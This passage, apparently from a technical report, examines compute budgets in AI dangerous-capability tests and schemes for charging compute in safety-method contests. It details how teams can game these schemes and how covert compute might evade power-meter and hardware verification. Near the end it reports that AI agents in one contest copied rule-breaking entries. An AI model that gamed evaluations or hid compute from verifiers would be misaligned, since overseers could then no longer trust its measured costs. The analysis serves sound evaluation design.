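These tests give the model some help that isn't counted in its budget. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, and they left the judge's tokens out of the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for a cyberattack, where the attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked, but someone asking an open scientific question may have nobody to confirm the answer. Giving the model uncounted feedback is still the cautious choice when testing for danger, but the evaluator should report results with and without it.

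### Different budgets for different questions

A dangerous-capability test is meant to find the most that a well-funded person could get from a model, so the evaluator should raise the budget until performance stops improving. Performance may still be improving at the largest budget the evaluator can afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, with no plateau. When there is no plateau, the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

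Testing with large budgets is expensive. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a set of 71 cyber tasks with five attempts at each. If every attempt used its full budget and tokens cost an assumed $1 per million, running the set would cost about $890 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $17,750 with 50 million. But an evaluation limited to what attackers can afford now may soon be out of date. If costs keep falling 13-fold per year, the rate Roodman estimated for a fixed benchmark score, the fall would offset the 20-fold difference between these two budgets in about 14 months.

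To compare defences, an evaluator needs an attack budget at which their results differ. For example, if a model fails when a template attack reaches 50% risk, all three trained stages of Tulu 3 pass at 20 TFLOPs per request, only stage 3 fails at 30, and all three fail at 60. The evaluator should give the attacker the same budget against each defence and repeat the comparison at several budgets, up to the resources of the strongest attacker the defences are supposed to stop. Each defence also needs its own compute limit, which should include its training.

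A fixed limit is also useful for comparing models over time. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that new results would remain comparable with old ones. That makes sense for a ranking, but the same test gives 2 hours under this limit and 14 hours with a larger budget, so the 2-hour figure would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

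## Which accounting schemes resist gaming?

A team can make its safety method appear to use less compute by moving work to where the evaluator doesn't count it. It can store answers to prompts it expects in the test, time its method after an earlier run has filled the caches, or try many versions and report only the best. It can also choose a chip that runs its code especially well, or overstate how many people will use the method. How much the team gains depends on the charging scheme, and none of the common schemes resists all five tactics on its own.

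### One submission under seven schemes

Suppose a team builds a text monitor from the 8-billion-parameter model in earlier examples, which needs 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs to read a 1,000-token query. The team tunes 200 configurations on 5,000 queries each. It then runs the best configuration on 10,000 prompts that it expects to see again and stores the answers.

search: 200 × 5,000 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs

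store: 10,000 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 1.6 × 10^17 FLOPs

The store contains 60% of the test's 5,000 queries, so the model runs only on the other 40%. Average run-time compute is therefore 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 6.4 × 10^12 FLOPs per query. A competing method that doesn't game the accounting uses the same model with one untuned prompt and no store, so it uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs per query.

| Scheme | Team's charge per query | Compared with the rival |
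|---|---|---|
| Run-time cost only | 6.4 × 10^12 FLOPs | 2.5 times cheaper |
| Full offline cost, charged to the test | 3.2 × 10^15 FLOPs | 200 times more expensive |
| Offline cost divided by a declared billion uses | 6.4 × 10^12 FLOPs | 2.5 times cheaper |
| Curve over uses | 3.2 × 10^15 at 5,000 uses, 6.4 × 10^12 at a billion | More expensive up to 1.7 million uses, then cheaper |
| All adaptation on the clock, with fresh tasks | 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs | Equal |
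| Charge for stored bytes | None; the package is 16 GB plus about 90 kB | Equal |
| Organiser runs the method on one machine | 6.4 × 10^12 FLOPs | 2.5 times cheaper |

The highest charge is about 500 times the lowest, although the monitor is the same in every row. With a billion declared uses, the offline share is only 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per query, or 0.25% of the run-time compute.

The next table rates each scheme on its own. The ratings assume, unless otherwise stated in the scheme, that the team knows the test queries in advance and does its own measuring. "Trust" means the scheme works only if the team reports its earlier work truthfully.

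| Scheme | Lookup table | Warm cache | Hidden search | Hardware-specific code | Inflated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time cost only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on unit | Resists |
| Full offline cost | Partly | Trust | Trust | Depends on unit | Resists |
| Cost divided by declared uses | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on unit | Fails |
| Curve over uses | Partly | Partly | Trust | Depends on unit | Resists |
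| Adaptation on the clock, fresh tasks | Resists | Resists | Partly | Fails | Resists |
| Charge for stored bytes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Organiser-run on one machine | Fails | Resists | Fails | Partly | Resists |

### Lookup tables

Looking up an answer takes almost no compute on any machine, so a lookup table evades a run-time charge even if the organiser reruns the method on known queries. Dividing the compute used to build the table by a declared number of uses also fails, because declaring a billion uses would reduce that charge to 1.6 × 10^8 FLOPs per query.

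If all offline compute is counted, this store uses more than it saves, since the team ran the model 10,000 times to avoid running it 3,000 times. But the team could instead copy the correct answers from a public dataset, which takes hardly any compute and would also raise its score. With 60% of the answers copied, a monitor with a true accuracy of 80% would score 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 80% = 92%.

A curve of cost against number of uses accounts for the cost of the store at low volumes. At high volumes, it relies on a marginal cost that the team measured with a 60% hit rate, which real traffic may never reach. The apparent break-even at 1.7 million uses comes entirely from the store.

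Charging by the byte barely penalizes a method for storing yes-or-no verdicts in a table. Each prompt needs an 8-byte fingerprint and one byte for the verdict, so 10,000 prompts take 90 kB, about six millionths of the model's size. The charge works better when answers are long or the size limit is tight, as it was in EfficientQA's smallest tracks.

Testing on fresh tasks makes it harder to game the accounting with a table of stored queries, because the table doesn't contain those tasks. If some did match stored queries, the compute saving would be genuine, provided that the test resembled real traffic.

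Database companies faced the same problem in the 1990s. *The Making of TPC-DS* (Nambiar and Poess, 2006) describes how an industry council released TPC-D, a benchmark of 17 long-running database queries, in 1994. Vendors responded with software that computed summaries in advance, and scores rose out of proportion to the machines' power. The council decided that TPC-D was "effectively broken" and replaced it in 1999 with two benchmarks. TPC-R let vendors prepare for known queries, but it attracted little interest and the council dropped it in 2006. TPC-H forbade vendors to use knowledge of the queries to optimise the database, but the queries were public, so engineers could still tune their software for them.

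### Warm caches

A team that reports only run-time cost can hide the cost of its first run, which fills the cache, by timing the second. Declaring a billion uses hides that cost just as well. The full offline rule counts filling the cache as earlier work, but the organiser learns of it only if the team reports it. The curve is again roughly right at low volumes if the team is honest, but too low at high volumes.

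A byte charge doesn't count caches stored outside the submitted package. Fresh tasks prevent this because no earlier run can have processed them, but each repeat needs new tasks or an empty cache. An organiser who runs the method can also start with empty caches, unless the monitor calls a commercial model whose cache belongs to the seller.

### Hidden search

The winning prompt takes the same compute to run and the same space to store whether it was the team's first attempt or its two-hundredth. Run-time charges, byte charges and organiser-run measurement therefore all leave out the compute used to find it.

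Full offline charging and the curve can include the cost of discarded trials, but only if the team reports them. If this team reported only the winning configuration and the store, its offline cost would appear as 2.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the full charge per query would fall from 3.2 × 10^15 to 5.4 × 10^13, about a sixtieth of the true figure. Dividing by declared uses fails even if the team reports every trial, because the team can declare enough uses to make the trials' cost per use negligible.

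Fresh tasks remove the inflation that comes from picking the highest score. That inflation could reach about 1.6 points if the team tuned on the test queries and all 200 configurations had a true accuracy of 80%. Counting adaptation during the test toward the compute budget also covers any search the method carries out then, but not search the team finished earlier.

The self-tuning rule in the first AlgoPerf contest counted all tuning done during the run but none done beforehand. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, one entry tried three fixed configurations in sequence on each workload. It took nearly twice as long as the baseline on average and scored 0.33, against 0.82 for the baseline. The baseline used a single configuration that its developers had already tuned for the contest.

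Before the contest, another developer trained a model on small tasks to act as an optimizer, then submitted two versions of it. The rule didn't count this training either. The two versions scored only 0.14 and 0.09, so the uncounted training didn't lead to a high score, but a better-funded attempt would have had the same exemption.

### Hardware-specific code

Whether a scheme that charges run-time or offline cost resists gaming depends on its unit. If the unit is seconds or dollars, a team can gain an advantage by choosing a chip that suits its method unusually well, but this doesn't help if the unit is FLOPs. Counting the time spent on adaptation fails when each team uses its own machine, because that time depends on the machine as well as the method.

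A byte charge resists gaming through hardware-specific code only because it ignores speed. Organiser-run measurement resists it only partly, because running every method on one machine stops teams from choosing a chip that favours their method but not from writing code for the chip they know the organiser will use.

### Inflated numbers of uses

Teams can easily inflate a declared number of uses, as explained in the section on work done before the test. The curve avoids this by letting readers choose the number. Fresh tasks, byte charges and organiser-run measurement don't use one. A run-time charge doesn't either, but it ignores offline compute, which gives every team the same advantage as declaring infinitely many uses.

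Full offline charging resists only if the organiser fixes the number of test queries. Otherwise a team could run more queries and spread its preparation more thinly. The designers of TPC-DS, the successor to TPC-H, closed this gap with a simple formula. Each simulated user, or stream, runs 99 queries twice, and vendors may add as many streams as they like. With S streams,

charged time = query time + maintenance time + 0.01 × S × loading time

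Loading includes building any precomputed summaries. The test runs 198 × S queries, so each query's share of the loading time is

(0.01 × S × loading time) ÷ (198 × S) = loading time ÷ 19,800

S cancels out, so adding streams doesn't dilute the charge. In effect, the council fixed the number of uses at 19,800 for everyone. Nambiar and Poess concede that the percentage might sound arbitrary but argue that a benchmark needs an impartial rule more than a perfect simulation of one company's database.

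With the same divisor, the rule would add 8.1 × 10^12 FLOPs per query for the invented team's store, bringing the team's total to about 1.45 × 10^13. That is only 9% below the honest rival's total, so the store would hardly be worth building. However, the rule wouldn't count the 200 configurations, because TPC-DS times the loading of the database but not the engineers' earlier experiments.

The council had learned from TPC-H that a measurement also needs to count toward the main score. TPC-H required vendors to measure loading time but left it out of that score, and vendors gave it little attention.

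### What an organiser can measure

An organiser can measure a method's run time, its size and its behaviour on fresh inputs without relying on the team. The check for stored answers is especially quick. The organiser runs 100 queries from the known test and 100 fresh ones, then compares the compute used on each set. The invented monitor would answer about 60 of the known queries from its store and none of the fresh ones. The fresh queries would take about 13 seconds on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed, and nobody would have to label them, because the check compares only compute.

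Monitors that call commercial models are an exception, because even their run-time cost depends partly on trusting the seller, who may charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't see. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes this accounting problem and suggests that sellers commit to a tamper-evident record of the tokens they bill.

Past search and private training are harder still, because they leave no reliable trace in the finished method. An organiser can rerun the trials that the team has declared, which would show whether the team described them accurately but wouldn't reveal any it left out. Repeating all 200 configurations would take about 36 hours on the A100, and a random sample of ten under two hours.

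### How far compute verification reaches

Researchers who study AI treaties and export controls have looked for ways to check reported compute without trusting the company that reports it. They designed their methods for much more compute than a typical contest entry uses. A training run of 10^25 FLOPs uses about 600,000 times as much compute as the invented team's search.

The simplest evidence is a cloud provider's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula

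compute = peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, one A100 would need about 130,000 seconds for the search. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the bill would be about $72. A team could submit that bill to support its claim, but the bill wouldn't show whether the team had a second account elsewhere.

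Compute accounting goes further by comparing declared uses with a data centre's total capacity. If the declared work fills nearly all of the capacity, little is left for anything else. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) specifies that the check covers only the clusters being accounted for. The match also has to be very close, because a team with one A100 could complete the hidden search using about 5% of its monthly capacity.

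An honest declaration of compute may not closely match what the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares 10^25 FLOPs when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The company hasn't hidden anything. The extra operations are calculations repeated during training, which is a common way to save memory.

Physical measurements have given mixed results. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power meter could not rule out. On A100 chips, the limit was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, and they found a way to hide at least 0.41 times that capacity in practice. With the strictest extra checks, the limit fell to 0.059 times declared capacity. That still leaves room for 1.6 × 10^18 undetected operations per day on one A100, so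 the team's search could be hidden by spreading it over about ten days.

Identifying the kind of work a GPU is doing may be easier than measuring how much it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that looks for hidden training in the electric current of a single GPU. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The detector needs a clean recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson didn't test it against an operator who adapts to it. It probably also wouldn't catch a hidden search for prompts, because trying out prompts is ordinary inference and would look much like the team's declared work.

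Another proposal is to attach the compute record to the result. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), secure processors pass on "receipts" that add up all the FLOPs behind a model's final parameters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could falsify this total by bringing in results from an earlier workload as outside data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) raises the same concern about a developer who starts from the parameters of an undisclosed training run. Prompts are even harder to trace, because a person can type in the winner of 200 trials and the hardware would record the typed prompt without the trials behind it.

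A verifier can also replay parts of a training run, although optimised training rarely gives exactly the same numbers twice. *OVIG* (2026) allows for small differences and checks only selected evidence, because cryptographic proofs of training still take a lot of compute for large models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that developers would accept checks that add 1% to training compute much more readily than checks that add 20%.

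All these methods can support a claim about work on known machines, but none can show that a team did no work elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre, explicitly excludes undeclared computers. That gap might be tolerable for a treaty, since it is hard to hide enough chips for a frontier training run, but not for a contest, where a team could evade the accounting with one rented GPU.

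### The price of enforcement

Effective checks against gaming can still require too much compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf contest took 49,240 machine-hours, equivalent to more than five and a half years on a single machine, even after the organisers cut the number of tuning trials from 20 to 5 to save compute.

Six of the 14 workloads were the held-out variants described earlier. If every run took equally long, the variants would account for about 21,000 of the hours. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed replacing them with one or two ordinary workloads and repeating each test three times instead of five. With one replacement, there would be nine workloads and (9 × 3) ÷ (14 × 5) = 39% as many runs.

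The 2026 contest dropped the variants, which made it cheaper to run but removed one of its few checks against tuning to the public workloads.

To save compute, the organisers considered a screening test with only three workloads. It identified weak entries, but its rankings could differ substantially from those on the full set. An organiser could therefore use such a test to decide which entries deserve a full evaluation, but not to choose the winner.

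For monitors, compute is a much smaller obstacle. Running the invented monitor on 5,000 fresh queries would take about 11 minutes on an A100, or less than 40 cents at $2 per hour. Labelling those queries would cost $12,500 if each label took five minutes and labellers earned $30 per hour. Organisers can share that cost across all entries in a round, but they have to pay it again for each new set of queries. They can reduce it by using many unlabelled queries to check costs and a smaller labelled set to check accuracy.

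### The case for combining schemes

The schemes fail in different ways, so an organiser can combine them. The organiser could reasonably run each monitor on a fixed machine with fresh queries and empty caches, have the team submit a log of its offline work, and publish a curve over the number of uses.

Under these rules, the invented team gains nothing from its store, because its measured marginal cost is 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs, the same as the rival's. Its total cost stays above the rival's at every volume. It can still leave its search out of the log, but this matters less as use grows:

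| Uses | Cost per query with honest log | Cost per query with hidden search |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 6.4 × 10^13 |
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |

The lie cuts the monitor's apparent cost to a fiftieth at 5,000 uses and to half at a million, but lowers it by only 0.1% at a billion. The combination therefore leaves a large company little to exploit, but in research comparisons and small deployments the organiser still has to trust the log.

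Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest run by OpenAI, limited both training time and submission size. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, entrants had at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train a small language model, and the model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes. The size limit keeps a team from storing much knowledge in its submission, and the time limit keeps it from spending hours recreating that knowledge after the run starts. Any training data used during the test must also fit within the 16 megabytes, according to the contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*

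Hidden search remained a problem. The FAQ acknowledged that "there is no perfectly clean line" between fair tuning and outside compute. It allowed entrants to tune settings over a series of runs, but not to try thousands of random seeds and submit the best without saying so. To claim a record, an entrant had to show with several runs that the improvement was unlikely to be luck. This protected against a single lucky run, but an entrant who hid enough failed runs could still submit several lucky ones.

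Judges can also reward qualities that a formula can't measure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, ran a 2026 contest on predicting the behaviour of neural networks from their parameters. It awarded some prizes by score and set aside $10,000 and $20,000 in its two phases for the best algorithmic idea. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that the judges are less interested in fine-tuned constants and careful performance optimisation. Teams submit a write-up of how they developed their method, tied to one submission the contest has already scored. Judging entries this way reduces the reward for search without measuring it, but entrants have to accept the judges' discretion.

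Each added rule may also exclude something useful. A 16-megabyte limit, for example, would rule out almost every text monitor. TPC-DS limits precomputed summaries but doesn't ban them, because real companies use them. It allows them for only a quarter of the data and charges for building them.

### The case for simple rules

Complicated rules create a fixed amount of work for every entrant, and a small team has fewer people to share it. In a 2024 version of its rules for MLPerf, MLCommons required participants to register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. The rules list ten kinds of mandatory files, two of which apply only in some cases. The sample schedule then has six review meetings in three weeks. Two doctoral students with a new monitor probably can't staff this work the way a chip company can.

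Organisers may also restrict entry to save their own resources. ARC Prize requires commercial models on its verified leaderboard to come from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue from their interfaces. It reasons that companies with many paying customers have less to gain from tuning a model to one benchmark. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it also excludes honest small companies. Others can post results on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify. ARC Prize may select an exceptional open-source entry for verification and reimburse up to $2,500, a quarter of the entry's spending limit.

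Simple rules have their own bias, though. A small team may prefer some paperwork to competing against a rich team whose preparation is free.

Parameter Golf suggests that a contest with strict limits can still attract many people if it is easy to enter. It received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, helped by a sponsor's $1 million in compute. Entrants submitted a script, a compressed model and automatically generated logs. The organisers couldn't inspect every entry themselves, especially when hundreds arrived in a day, so they built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. They also independently reproduced the record-setting entries.

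The best compromise is probably to run automatic checks that need little compute on every entry, and compute-heavy checks only on the leaders. With 2,000 monitors like the invented one, running each on 5,000 fresh queries would take about 360 GPU-hours. Repeating the full declared search for the top five would take another 180. The automatic checks have to come quickly. In Parameter Golf, entries that broke the rules sometimes got unusually good scores, and other participants' AI agents copied them and built more invalid entries on the same idea.
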